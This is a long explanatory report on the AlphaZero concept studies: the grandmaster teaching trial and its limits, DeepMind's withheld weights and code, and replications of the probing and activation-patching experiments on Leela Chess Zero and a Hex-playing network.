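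The researchers assign a second puzzle to the same concept. In it, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2 and later advances the pawn in front of its king to b4, giving up the pawn to gain space. The grandmaster missed this plan too. After seeing the solution, the player called 21.Qd2 useful but the b4 advance "not natural". The players also used the word "clever" in their comments on these two puzzles.

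Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving piece placement. They admit that what the two examples share may not be obvious. One is a queen sacrifice that works because of a pawn on h6, the other is a pawn advance in front of the player's own king, and most chess players would not see them as the same idea.

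The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before teaching and two of the four new ones afterward, finding 24.Bb3 for White and 22…Bc6 for Black. Schut and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that people can learn the concept.

Chance could also explain it. The players solved 25% of all puzzles before teaching. Someone with a 25% chance of solving each puzzle gets none out of four about 32% of the time, and two or more out of four about 26% of the time. The first result would be followed by the second for roughly one concept in 12. The trial had 13 concepts, so one such example would be unsurprising even if nobody had learned anything.

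The chess blogger who wrote *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* doubts that overlooking 9.Bg5 reveals a missing concept. Strong players know that a bishop can provoke a pawn move, but to see why it matters here, they must also calculate that a queen sacrifice four moves later works with the pawn on h6 and fails with it on h7. The blogger adds that the pawn on h6 also weakens Black's usual plan of advancing the f-pawn, and argues that weighing such details against each other is often harder than noticing the idea.

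This objection is strong for 9.Bg5, because Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea. They suggest that what AlphaZero does with the weakness may be new. A player could learn from the solution that such sacrifices deserve attention, but would still have to calculate whether one works in each new position.

### A move the player rejected

Teaching another concept did not have the intended effect. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a player who found AlphaZero's move 33.g4 in the first test, before seeing any of its lines, but rejected its move 18.a4 in the final test.

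The player rejected the move, which suggests that they had at least seen it and probably had trouble judging it. This fits the blogger's view that players often see an idea and then misjudge it. It also shows that solving one puzzle is a poor guide to whether someone can apply the concept in another. The two positions may require very different calculations even if AlphaZero's line scores higher on the same vector in both.

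Schut and colleagues name overthinking as one possible influence on the results. A player who has just spent an hour studying surprising solutions may distrust an ordinary move or look for a hidden point that isn't there. Studying the solutions could therefore have helped on some puzzles and hurt on others.

The preprint also records an objection to AlphaZero's move 58…g4 in a different puzzle, and the researchers describe one of the puzzles as a shortcoming. Each test has only four puzzles per concept, so one doubtful puzzle makes up a quarter of the score.

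### Other explanations for the higher scores

All four players improved, but the trial had no control group. A suitable control group would have taken both tests and spent the hour between them studying AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. The researchers had made this kind of comparison with the student networks but not with people, so it is unclear whether the players improved because of the concept examples or because they spent an hour with AlphaZero's lines.

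*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a controlled chess-teaching experiment in which researchers recommended good moves to learners and then tested them on forks and pins. Some learners received no explanation of the moves, some received placebo explanations, and others received explanations they could act on. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in puzzle difficulty could not favour one form of teaching. Forks and pins are far simpler than AlphaZero's plans, and grandmasters would be harder to recruit, but the same comparison would work at any level.

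The grandmasters, by contrast, solved different puzzles before and after teaching because they had seen the solutions to the first set. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with only four puzzles in each set, one set could easily have been harder by chance. No two players shared a concept, so no puzzle appeared in one player's first test and another's final test. If two players had received the same puzzles in opposite orders, the researchers could have estimated how hard each set was, but they would have tested fewer concepts.

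Practice may have helped as well. By the final test, the players had spent three hours on similar puzzles and knew what the researchers expected. Grandmasters analyse difficult positions for a living, so they probably gained little from general puzzle practice. But they could have learned patterns in this set, for example that the answer was often a quiet move and seldom the most natural one.

Schut and colleagues call this possibility priming, and concede that the players may have improved partly because they started to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They also argue that top players do this anyway and are less open to priming than weaker ones. That is plausible, but the first test gives some reason for doubt. One player solved none of 12 puzzles and then 5 of 12 after an hour of study, which is harder to explain if the players had already been searching for AlphaZero's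 kind of move.

Another reason is that student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, so the prototypes taught them more than that concept. The final test could have shown whether the same was true of the players if it had included puzzles from concepts they had not studied. A similar improvement on both sets of puzzles would point to priming or a general lesson about AlphaZero's style, while a larger improvement on the studied concepts would be evidence that the players had learned them.

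Scoring is another problem, because the study gave credit only for AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its moves are usually excellent, but a position can have more than one good move. A player who chose a move almost as good as AlphaZero's received no credit, and a player who got better at guessing AlphaZero's preferences could gain points without playing stronger chess. The researchers also point out that AlphaZero tries to play optimally, while people choose moves that will be difficult for a human opponent with limited time. A grandmaster could therefore be marked wrong for a move that would be sensible in a tournament.

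A fairer score would measure how much worse each player's move was than the best move, as judged by a strong engine other than AlphaZero. This would show whether the players' moves became better or only more like AlphaZero's. Calculating this score requires the players' individual answers, which Schut and colleagues have withheld for privacy reasons.

### Agreement, learning and novelty

The four players agreed with AlphaZero in 24 of 51 puzzles after studying its lines, compared with 13 of 52 before. This describes what happened in the trial, whatever caused the improvement. Whether other grandmasters would improve in the same way is much less certain.

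The claim that the players learned a concept also requires evidence that they acquired something specific to it and could apply it in new positions. The final test used new positions, and the marking rule required suitable reasoning, so the players did not simply memorize solutions. But they never knew which puzzles belonged together, and nobody asked them to sort positions by concept or say what the positions in a group had in common. Their gains could have come from many small lessons about individual positions.

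A trial could test for this more directly. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), an experiment outside chess, compared groups that could inherit a strategy from an AI system with human-only groups. Participants wrote down their strategies before and after learning from a demonstrator, so the researchers could check whether they described the machine's counterintuitive strategy as well as whether they performed better. This would be harder with the chess concepts, because there is no agreed description to compare the players' answers with. Schut and colleagues describe one concept only as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In their example, AlphaZero retreats its queen with Qc1 to regroup on the other wing, whereas most players would continue the attack with Rxh5.

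A sorting task could test whether players had learned a concept from AlphaZero without requiring them to describe it. Researchers could show players a new position and ask which of two groups of puzzles they had studied it resembled. Players who had learned the concept should choose the right group more often than chance.

The trial was not designed to show that a concept is new to chess. A grandmaster can miss a move because the idea is unknown, because a familiar idea is hard to recognize in the position, or because of a miscalculation. Any of these could explain the low scores in the first test. The players also solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, with reasoning that the researchers accepted, so they could already find some of AlphaZero's plans.

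The players' comments are better evidence of novelty than their scores. The players have studied chess at the highest level since childhood, and one of them called an idea "something new". But their comments are about single moves and plans, not the category that AlphaZero's vector is supposed to represent. Schut and colleagues accept that each element of the 9.Bg5 concept is already known, but describe the combination in these positions as novel. A larger trial of the same design would not settle whether such a combination counts as a new concept.

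*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) reports that experts found AI-generated puzzles more creative, enjoyable and counterintuitive than puzzles from books. But a position can earn such praise without teaching anyone an idea that carries over to other positions. Similarly, the grandmasters' comments "clever" and "very nice" show that they found AlphaZero's plans attractive. That makes the plans worth studying, but the comments don't measure what the players learned.

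### Later responses

Other researchers have sometimes cited the result without its qualifications. *Maia-2* (2024), a paper about a program that predicts the moves of human players at different levels, cites the study to support the statement that AlphaZero has knowledge beyond existing human knowledge that people can ultimately learn. That statement combines the claims about novelty and learning and omits the size of the trial. *Maia-2* appeared before the PNAS version of the study, but the preprint already included the scores.

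The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* was more reserved about the teaching and more enthusiastic about the method. The blogger was unsure how much the grandmasters had learned, but hoped that engines could one day identify the concepts in a position. Players could then find the kinds of position they handle badly and practise them. The concepts would not need to be new for this, but engines would need to recognize them reliably, which matters more to ordinary players than whether a world champion already knows them.

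No follow-up trial with grandmasters is known from 2025 or 2026. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the AlphaZero studies as pioneering and notes that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge of superhuman chess programs to teach people. It uses data from billions of interactions to select puzzles that improve a player's learning. Work on that scale can measure learning far more precisely than a trial with four participants, but most people who solve online puzzles are far from the frontier of chess knowledge.

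Schut and colleagues suggest letting players interact with AlphaZero in a future trial. A grandmaster who preferred 9.Be3 could play it, see AlphaZero's reply, and find out why the pawn on h7 makes the queen sacrifice fail. This might teach more than a printed line, because players could test their own moves. A control group would also be more important, since hours of analysis with a superhuman opponent could improve anyone's play whether or not the positions shared a concept.

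## What DeepMind released and which claims need the weights

Only DeepMind has a working copy of AlphaZero, so outsiders cannot run a trial in which grandmasters play against it. They can use what DeepMind has published to check some of the claims in the two studies directly. They can test other claims only on a different network, and they cannot test some at all.

### What is public

In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero's design and printed ten of its games against Stockfish. The 2018 paper added more games and pseudocode, a Python outline of the search, self-play and training. The outline leaves out the rules of chess and the network, but a programmer can fill these in to build a similar program.

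Each PNAS article ends with a list of the data that readers can obtain. For the study of human concepts, McGrath and colleagues deposited "move trees" and "factorized representation data" online. The move trees compare AlphaZero's preferences with human players' choices in selected positions, mostly from openings. The factorized data are the factors from non-negative matrix factorization, which readers can view as heat maps for a range of positions. The researchers withheld AlphaZero's code, weights and activations. Their list of deposited data does not include the positions they sampled for the probes.

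The deposit is on Google's cloud storage. The article gives no separate permanent identifier for it, so readers depend on Google to keep it at the same address.

In the supplement to their study of new concepts, Schut and colleagues published all the prototypes from the grandmaster trial and each player's total score. They withheld AlphaZero's code and games and the players' individual answers. They do not mention the weights or the concept vectors in their statement.

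| Work | Public | Withheld or not listed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero papers, 2017 and 2018 | Design, main training settings, pseudocode, selected games | Weights, full training code |
| Study of human concepts | Methods, probe plots for two runs, move trees, activation factors | Weights, checkpoints, activations, AlphaZero's code, sampled positions |
| Study of new concepts | Method, trial puzzles, some of AlphaZero's lines, total scores | Weights, checkpoints, concept vectors, AlphaZero's code and games, individual answers |

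The 2025 statement is the most recent one known. As of December 2026, DeepMind is not known to have released AlphaZero's weights, checkpoints or training code.

### The reasons DeepMind gives

McGrath and colleagues write that sharing the code, weights or activations would be "technically infeasible at present." They do not explain why.

The activations could be hard to share because of their size. At four bytes per number, the 20 layers produce about 1.3 megabytes of activations for each position. The 160,000 positions for a single concept would take up about 210 gigabytes, and the researchers analysed many checkpoints.

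The weights are much smaller. The network has about 23 million, which would take up about 92 megabytes. The 1,000 checkpoints from a full training run would take up about 92 gigabytes. The file might be awkward to use without DeepMind's software, but the network uses standard operations, and the papers describe its layers in enough detail for an outsider to rebuild it.

Schut and colleagues give a different reason for withholding AlphaZero's code and games, which they call "proprietary." They withhold the grandmasters' answers for privacy, which is understandable in a trial with four famous participants. They give no separate reason for withholding the weights.

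### The journal's rules

PNAS expected more openness than this, though it allowed exceptions. In January 2022, ten months before the first study appeared there, its *Editorial and Journal Policies* required authors to make algorithms and code available to readers, for example on GitHub, and to disclose any restrictions in detail when they submitted an article. The rules on code did not mention neural network weights.

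In 2020, PNAS required authors to supply algorithms and code to qualified researchers on request, as with antibodies or cloned DNA. The journal had since tightened its rule on code, but even under the older rule, an outsider could have asked for AlphaZero's code.

The published statements disclose restrictions, as the policy required, but do not provide the code. The policy set no standard for acceptable exceptions, so whether the articles complied depends on which ones the editors were willing to accept. The policy may also have changed before the second article appeared in 2025.

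DeepMind could publish the code for its analyses without releasing the network, because a program that fits a probe or solves for a concept vector does not need to contain any of AlphaZero's code. Neither data statement lists such a program. The code for the second study would show what condition the researchers added to stop the optimization from returning a vector of zeros, which is one of the open questions about that study.

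Other journals have clearer rules for code that authors cannot publish. PLOS Computational Biology's *Code Availability* policy lets authors withhold code only for specific legal or ethical reasons, and they must then explain how others can request access. Editors and reviewers should have the code from submission, and PLOS's *Code Sharing Guidance* suggests sharing it with them through private links. Neither AlphaZero article includes instructions for requesting access.

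Many other researchers also withhold code. *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, a case study by the scientific publishers' association STM, covers *Science*, which published the 2018 AlphaZero paper. Every *Science* paper in the period examined had a data availability statement, and 69% shared data, but many authors had not shared the code needed.

### Checks that need only published material

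The strength of a printed puzzle move is the easiest claim to check. Schut and colleagues write that in one position, the queen retreat Qc1 is White's only way to keep an advantage. Anyone can enter the position into a current chess engine and compare Qc1 with the other legal moves. The engine should keep searching until the order of the best moves stops changing, because AlphaZero's plan takes many moves to carry out and a short search might undervalue it. The same method could test whether White loses in the queen-sacrifice line of the 9.Bg5 puzzle if Black's pawn is still on h7.

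An engine could check all of the roughly 100 trial puzzles in this way and count those with two almost equally good moves. This would show how often the trial could have marked a good answer wrong, but not which players lost points. It also would not show whether the puzzles for one concept have anything in common, since a move can be excellent without being part of a wider pattern.

Outsiders can also reanalyse published results. For the matches from tactical and positional openings, the preprint by McGrath and colleagues gives wins, draws and losses, from 1,000 games per set of openings in each pairing. The last column below leaves out the draws:

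| Checkpoints | Openings | Later one won | Drawn | Later one lost | Its share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 95.3% |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 98.5% |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 90.9% |

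The later checkpoint had a larger Elo lead in the tactical openings, but in both pairings it won a larger share of the decisive games in the positional openings. The result therefore depends on whether draws count, so this comparison, which can be made without AlphaZero's weights, gives little support to the idea that tactics came first.

Outsiders can check the human half of the openings comparison without AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues used all 135 games from 1400 to 1800 in ChessBase's commercial database, so anyone who buys it can count the first moves and check the reported entropy of 0.33 bits. That figure depends on the few games, about eight at most, that did not begin with 1. e4. For most of the 20th century, the researchers randomly sampled roughly 10,000 games per decade, so a recount would give slightly different numbers.

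### Stable and unstable findings

Some claims in the two studies are about what AlphaZero's training method tends to produce, while others are about one particular set of weights. An independent network is a much better test of claims about the method than of claims about those weights.

One general claim is that self-play training makes many human chess concepts predictable from a network's activations. DeepMind found this in both training runs it probed. If self-play training reliably has this effect, a network that someone else trains the same way should show it too. If that network didn't, it would be evidence against the claim, unless a difference in design or training explained the result.

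Such differences can matter even when the general claim is true. McGrath and colleagues gave the program that generates the training games an updated network every 1,000 steps, or 25 times before familiar openings began to appear. A different schedule would change the step at which those openings appear, so an outsider comparing results should pay more attention to the order of events than to the step numbers.

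Training other networks cannot verify DeepMind's figures on the reply to the Ruy Lopez, because its four runs split evenly between the Berlin defence and 3…a6. An independent network's preference for either move would neither confirm nor refute the figures for the Berlin runs, so a reporting mistake in them could go unnoticed.

Outsiders could still study how often each preference arises, but they would need many training runs. Suppose they trained ten networks and all ten preferred 3…a6. Only two of the 14 runs, both from DeepMind's four, would then have chosen the Berlin. If every run had the same chance of choosing it, the two that did would both be DeepMind's about 7% of the time, so this result would be only moderate evidence that DeepMind's networks were unusual.

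Findings from a single training run, such as Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints, are the hardest to judge because nobody knows whether another run would give the same results. In the PNAS article on new concepts, Schut and colleagues do not report repeating their search on a second run. If researchers looked for the same concepts in an open network and failed to find them, there would be at least two possible explanations: the original result might be wrong, or the concepts might arise only in some networks. DeepMind could help distinguish between them by repeating the search on another of its own runs.

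### Why a concept vector does not transfer

A concept vector has meaning only in the network it came from, so outsiders could not use AlphaZero's vectors in Leela Chess Zero even if DeepMind published them and the two networks' layers were the same size.

The order of the 256 planes in the body of the network is arbitrary. If someone rearranged the planes and changed the weights to match, the network would play exactly the same chess. The planes can be arranged in 256 × 255 × … × 1 orders, a number with 507 digits, and nothing in training makes one order more likely than another.

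For example, suppose a layer's three activations are (5, 0, 1) for some position. The concept vector (1, 0, 0) gives this position a score of 5. A copy of the network with its units in a different order would choose the same moves, but it might produce (0, 1, 5) for this position, and the same vector would then give a score of 0.

Networks from separate training runs differ in more than the order of their planes. One network may keep a piece of information mostly in one plane, while another spreads it over many or does not represent it at all. Researchers can run the whole discovery method on an open network, but the vectors they get would be new findings and could not show whether DeepMind calculated its own correctly.

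The prototypes are easier to transfer because a chess position is the same for every program. Outsiders can give the published prototypes to another network and look for a direction that its activations share. Finding one would suggest that the positions have something in common, though that might not be what AlphaZero's vector represents.

### What each claim requires

In the table, "final weights" means the weights of the fully trained network in the study concerned.

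| Claim | What a direct check requires | What outsiders can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Qc1 is White's only way to keep an advantage | Published material | Analyse the position with another engine |
| Early human games nearly all began with 1. e4 | Published material and ChessBase's database | Count the first moves |
| Self-play training makes many human concepts predictable | Another network | Fit the same kind of probes |
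| Some concepts fade in the later layers | Another network | Compare its layers |
| Basic openings appear in a short burst | Another network's series of checkpoints | Follow its opening moves during training |
| One run gives the Berlin defence 92.8% | That run's final weights | Compare the figure with the deposited move trees |
| A probe predicts most of the variation in Stockfish's score from layer 10 | Final weights | Measure the score in another network |
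| Attack and defence separated AlphaZero's checkpoints at 32,000 and 64,000 steps | Those checkpoints, or the games Kramnik read | Study the checkpoints of another program |
| AlphaZero's games have a higher rank in layer 19 than human games | Final weights and AlphaZero's games | Make the same comparison in another network |
| A particular concept vector passes the novelty filter | Final weights, the vector and both samples of games | Test the filter on another network's vectors |
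| An early version of AlphaZero learns from the prototypes | Final weights and the series of checkpoints | Train an early version of another program |
| The four players solved more puzzles after teaching | Their individual answers | Check the published totals |
| Grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's examples | New human participants | Run a new trial with the published puzzles |

A new trial could include the control group that the first one lacked, but it would have only about eight positions per concept, and players who had read the paper would already know some of the solutions.

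### Extensions closed to outsiders

The weights would also allow new experiments on AlphaZero, which may be more valuable than recalculating published numbers. For example, researchers could fit better probes to the same activations. McGrath and colleagues name several candidates, including minimum description length probing, which measures how much the activations help to compress a list of concept values. This method accounts for how hard the concept is to extract as well as how accurately the probe predicts it. It might show whether AlphaZero lacks the pawn concepts with low scores or whether the original probes were too sparse to find them.

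Interventions are another possibility. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues amplified vectors for known strategic themes by replacing a layer's activations z with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

Here v is the concept vector, α sets the strength of the change, and β sets the size of the added vector relative to the activations. The researchers found that β = 0.01 worked best overall. With that value and α = 0.1, the formula shrinks the activations by 10% and adds a vector 0.1% of their original length.

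The shrinking is therefore 100 times larger than the addition and could change the network's move by itself, so a fair test needs a control that only shrinks the activations, as well as the comparison with random directions. Schut and colleagues found that more accurate concept vectors brought larger improvements, which suggests that the direction matters, but the controls would test this more directly. Researchers with the weights could run both controls, and could also amplify the new concepts to see whether AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves.

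Outsiders also cannot try other measures of novelty on AlphaZero's vectors or check the existing filter on well-known concepts. They cannot look for concepts that a weighted sum would miss, a search that Schut and colleagues leave for future work.

Outsiders can't find new prototypes either, because that requires AlphaZero's search, its activations and the concept vector. With a few hundred prototypes per concept instead of eight, chess players could look for a common theme much more thoroughly and test it on positions they hadn't used to formulate it.

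### How much the missing weights matter

Outsiders arguably do not need AlphaZero's weights. Few people care whether one network gave a move 92.8% or 91%. The more interesting question is whether a program that has never seen a human game can develop human concepts, and an independent network gives better evidence on this than repeating the calculation on AlphaZero. Running the same code on the same weights would also repeat any flaw in the method.

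McGrath and colleagues make this kind of replication practical by giving the learning rates, the number of positions in each training step, the amount of noise in the self-play games and the rules for ending lost games early. They also describe how they fitted the probes and which penalties they tried. They repeated the probes on a second training run and compared the opening preferences of up to four runs, so the main results do not depend on a single network.

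Both articles also went through peer review. PNAS sends research papers to at least two independent experts, who can judge whether the methods suit the question but do not normally repeat the calculations. These reviewers missed visible mistakes in both articles: the misprinted match score in one and the impossible standard error in the other. Similar mistakes in the unpublished calculations would be much harder to find.

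The case is strong for the study of human concepts, whose main claims are general and whose methods are well documented. It is much weaker for the study of new concepts, which makes claims about particular vectors and does not fully specify the optimization. The article also doesn't report repeating the study on another run. Tests on another network could show that the general approach works, but not that these 13 concepts are new, or even that each is a single concept.

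### Partial access

DeepMind could make many of these checks possible without publishing AlphaZero. The smallest useful release would be the score v·z for each of the trial's 13 concepts on 100,000 public positions, a total of 1.3 million numbers or about 5 megabytes. Researchers could fit probes to predict these scores from an open network's activations. A successful probe would show that the open network contains similar information, even though its activations are arranged differently.

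Outsiders could check more if DeepMind published the activations themselves. AlphaZero limits them to values between 0 and 15, so one byte could store each of them with an error of at most 0.03. The activations for 160,000 positions would then take up 2.6 gigabytes per layer, or 52 gigabytes for all 20 layers. With these files and the positions, outsiders could recompute probes for the final network, try better ones and test for correlated concepts. They still could not study new positions, or change the activations and observe the effect on AlphaZero.

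DeepMind could host AlphaZero on a server where users enter a position and receive the policy prior, the value and the search's top line. This would also allow the interactive lessons that Schut and colleagues propose for grandmasters. If the server let users add a vector to a chosen layer, they could run interventions. Users would have to trust that the server was running the network from the study, but for the first study they could compare its outputs with the deposited move trees.

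DeepMind could also give AlphaZero's weights to approved researchers under a licence, as it has done with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. When it published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, it offered a web server with limited use but did not release the code. Many scientists objected that they could not check or build on the work. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code and began to provide the weights to academic researchers on request, for non-commercial use.

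A similar arrangement for AlphaZero would let a few independent groups recompute the results and report whether the numbers matched. For the study of new concepts, they would need the concept vectors, samples of AlphaZero's games and three sets of weights: the final network, the 512,000-step checkpoint used to find disagreements with it, and the 16,000-step student. The weights would total less than 300 megabytes.

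## Repeating the studies on open chess networks

Outsiders have no access to AlphaZero, so they have to test DeepMind's claims on other networks. Most have used Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which often finishes just behind Stockfish in computer chess competitions (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). Two other programs are also relevant to the claims: one that learned the board game Hex by AlphaZero's method, and a chess network that DeepMind did release openly.

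### How closely Leela follows AlphaZero

AlphaZero's training needed thousands of specialised processors. The Leela project instead uses volunteers' computers to generate self-play games and send them to a central server, which trains the network. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, the network learns from the search's visit counts and the games' results, as AlphaZero's did.

The closest match to AlphaZero is T30, a family of Leela networks with the same convolutional design. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) reports that the project has published the finished T30 networks and checkpoints from their training. Outsiders can therefore follow a network's development, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. But the number of games between Leela's versions varies, so nobody can match a T30 checkpoint to a particular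 AlphaZero training step, and only the order in which concepts appear can be compared.

Leela also encodes chess slightly differently from AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) describes an input of 112 planes, compared with AlphaZero's 119, and an output of 1,858 moves, compared with 4,672. The shorter list mostly leaves out moves that would carry a piece past the edge of the board, so the difference in outputs should matter little.

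Later Leela networks are transformers, the design behind language models. One of them, T82, has 15 layers and keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention weight that determines how much information one square receives from the other. Information can cross the board in a single layer, whereas in AlphaZero it travels at most two squares per residual layer. A concept could therefore appear earlier in T82 than in AlphaZero because of the design alone.

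T82 also learned differently from AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it trained on the search results of an earlier Leela network, not on its own games. Its knowledge still comes from self-play, but its training history would show a network learning to copy a strong teacher.

| Network | Design | What it learned from |
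|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Convolutional, 20 layers, about 23 million weights | Its own games and searches |
| Leela T30 | Convolutional, 20 residual blocks | Games and searches by successive Leela versions |
| Leela T82 | Transformer, 15 layers, 109 million weights | Searches by an earlier Leela network |
| Hex program | 8 layers of 512 units | Its own games and searches |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | Transformer, 18 layers, 270 million weights | Stockfish's evaluations |

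Leela's design has since moved further from AlphaZero's. Monroe and colleagues report that their newer transformer design added more than 100 Elo points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The older, weaker T30 is a better stand-in for AlphaZero, but researchers who want to trace a computation from square to square have mostly chosen the transformers.

### Human concepts in Leela

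Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the concept probes on T30. They probed for eight yes/no concepts, including check, threats to either player's queen, doubled pawns, and whether a player has more pieces than the opponent. They fitted the same kind of sparse linear probe to every residual block at 12 checkpoints, most of them from early in training, and added a set of random labels as a control.

They describe the results as strikingly similar to DeepMind's. T30 first came to represent check strongly, and soon afterwards threats to the two queens. This supports the claim that self-play training makes human concepts predictable from a network's activations, and it is better evidence than DeepMind's own second run because a different group trained T30 with different software and hardware. If the probes had failed on T30, the mismatch would have been serious, since T30 and AlphaZero have nearly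 the same design.

The repeat covers only eight concepts, while the original study had more than 200. None of the eight is a Stockfish evaluation term, and readers have to compare plots to judge how similar the results are. The printed formula for the score mistakenly adds up the differences between the probe's answers and the right ones, so a perfect probe would score −1. The text correctly describes the intended score as accuracy corrected for guessing.

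Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, tested Stockfish's evaluation terms. They were building a program that writes chess commentary and wanted concepts to guide it. They scored 200,000 positions with Stockfish 8 and, for each of 21 concepts, kept the 5% with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest. They fitted a linear classifier to the last layer before the heads in T78, another Leela network. The classifier put new positions in the right group 91% of the time on average. Accuracy was close to 100% for space and mobility, about 95% for king safety, and only 75% to 77% for the bishop terms.

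This is weaker support than the high accuracy suggests, because the classifier was never given the middle 90% of positions. Kim and colleagues also report no comparison with the raw input or an untrained network, so some of these concepts may have been just as easy to read from the board. Their result adds to the concepts that researchers have found in Leela, but it comes from one layer of one finished network, so it doesn't test DeepMind's claims about when and where concepts emerge.

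None of the open studies in this group repeated the other training observations. None followed Leela's opening moves from checkpoint to checkpoint, estimated piece values from its evaluations, or had a grandmaster compare its versions. T30's public checkpoints would allow all three.

### A test of use in Hex

Like DeepMind's probes, the probes on Leela cannot show whether the network uses what they find. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tried to address this limitation in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling six-sided cells and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They studied a program that had learned to play on a 9×9 board by AlphaZero's method.

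One of the nine concepts they tested is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects the pieces, so a player can treat the two pieces as already joined.

The researchers first probed for each concept at 21 checkpoints, using about 2,500 boards per concept. As a stricter control than DeepMind's random labels, they moved every cell of the board to a new place, using the same rearrangement each time. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns, so a probe that did equally well on them would be learning the task by itself. The final score is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones.

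They then built 100 boards per concept to test the program's play. In a bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the program could use all seven concepts that help a player connect pieces. It did worse on the two concepts for identifying worthless cells, and still made pointless moves in about a quarter of those tests. The researchers suggest this is because training rewards a slow win as much as a quick one.

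These results support the view that a program trained with AlphaZero's method both represents and uses concepts. But they are only indirect evidence about chess, and we would have learned little about AlphaZero from a negative result because the game was different and the network much smaller.

Lovering and colleagues also found that play improved before the probes' accuracy did, and that the program passed the tests with search before the network could pass them alone. They conclude that search discovers concepts and the network learns them later. This fits AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns from the search. But a search can find the saving move in a bridge test by ruling out every other move as losing, without representing a bridge. They concede that all the tests of useful connections could be read as one task, stopping a chain that is about to win. They did not alter the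 network's activations to see whether its play depended on them.

### From correlation to cause

Altering activations can show which ones the network uses, which a probe alone cannot. Suppose two activations, a and b, are both high when there is a mate threat, and the next layer computes 3a + 0b. A probe could detect the threat from either one, but only setting a to zero would change the next layer's result and possibly the move.

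Jenner and colleagues did this kind of experiment on T82, without search, to test whether the network looks ahead. They used puzzles with one winning move and a known best line. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4. The mate is the third move, counting each side's moves separately. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the mate, its activations on h4 should affect that choice.

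The main technique is called activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the right move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects the network's preferred move. Run the network again and save its activations.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the activations on one square in one layer with the saved ones.
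4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure the fall in the log-odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)).

The researchers chose changes that had little effect on a weaker Leela network, to target whatever T82 could do that the weaker network could not.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares without a special role in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

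They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

Another 78 of the network's 360 heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from passing on the consequences of the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Doing the same to heads that follow other pieces had little effect, so the drop is not just due to general damage to the network.

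Finally, they fitted a probe that compares pairs of squares:

score(y) = (Uh_y)·(Vh_x) + c

Here h_x holds the activations on the first move's target square, h_y holds those on a candidate square y, and U, V and c are fitted. The probe predicts the square with the highest score as the third move's target. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

McGrath and colleagues concluded only that AlphaZero arguably encoded some one-step planning. The evidence for look-ahead in T82 is considerably stronger, because the experiments changed the network's choice of move. This evidence supports the general claim that a network of this kind can learn to look ahead without an external search. The claim has not been tested on AlphaZero's network, which could not use the same mechanism because it has no attention heads.

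The choice of puzzles also limits the result. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the roughly 22,500 that T82 solved and the weaker network did not. These are sharp positions with a single best line, where look-ahead is most useful, so the experiments do not show how often the network uses it in ordinary play.

### Longer lines and overridden solutions

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line. The fifth move's square affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varied greatly. Probes predicted the seventh move better than chance but with low accuracy, so seven moves may be close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

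Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the mechanism also varies between these groups. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, as on g6. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. In a separate set of 609 puzzles with an alternative winning line, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. T82 therefore seems to represent more than one line, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

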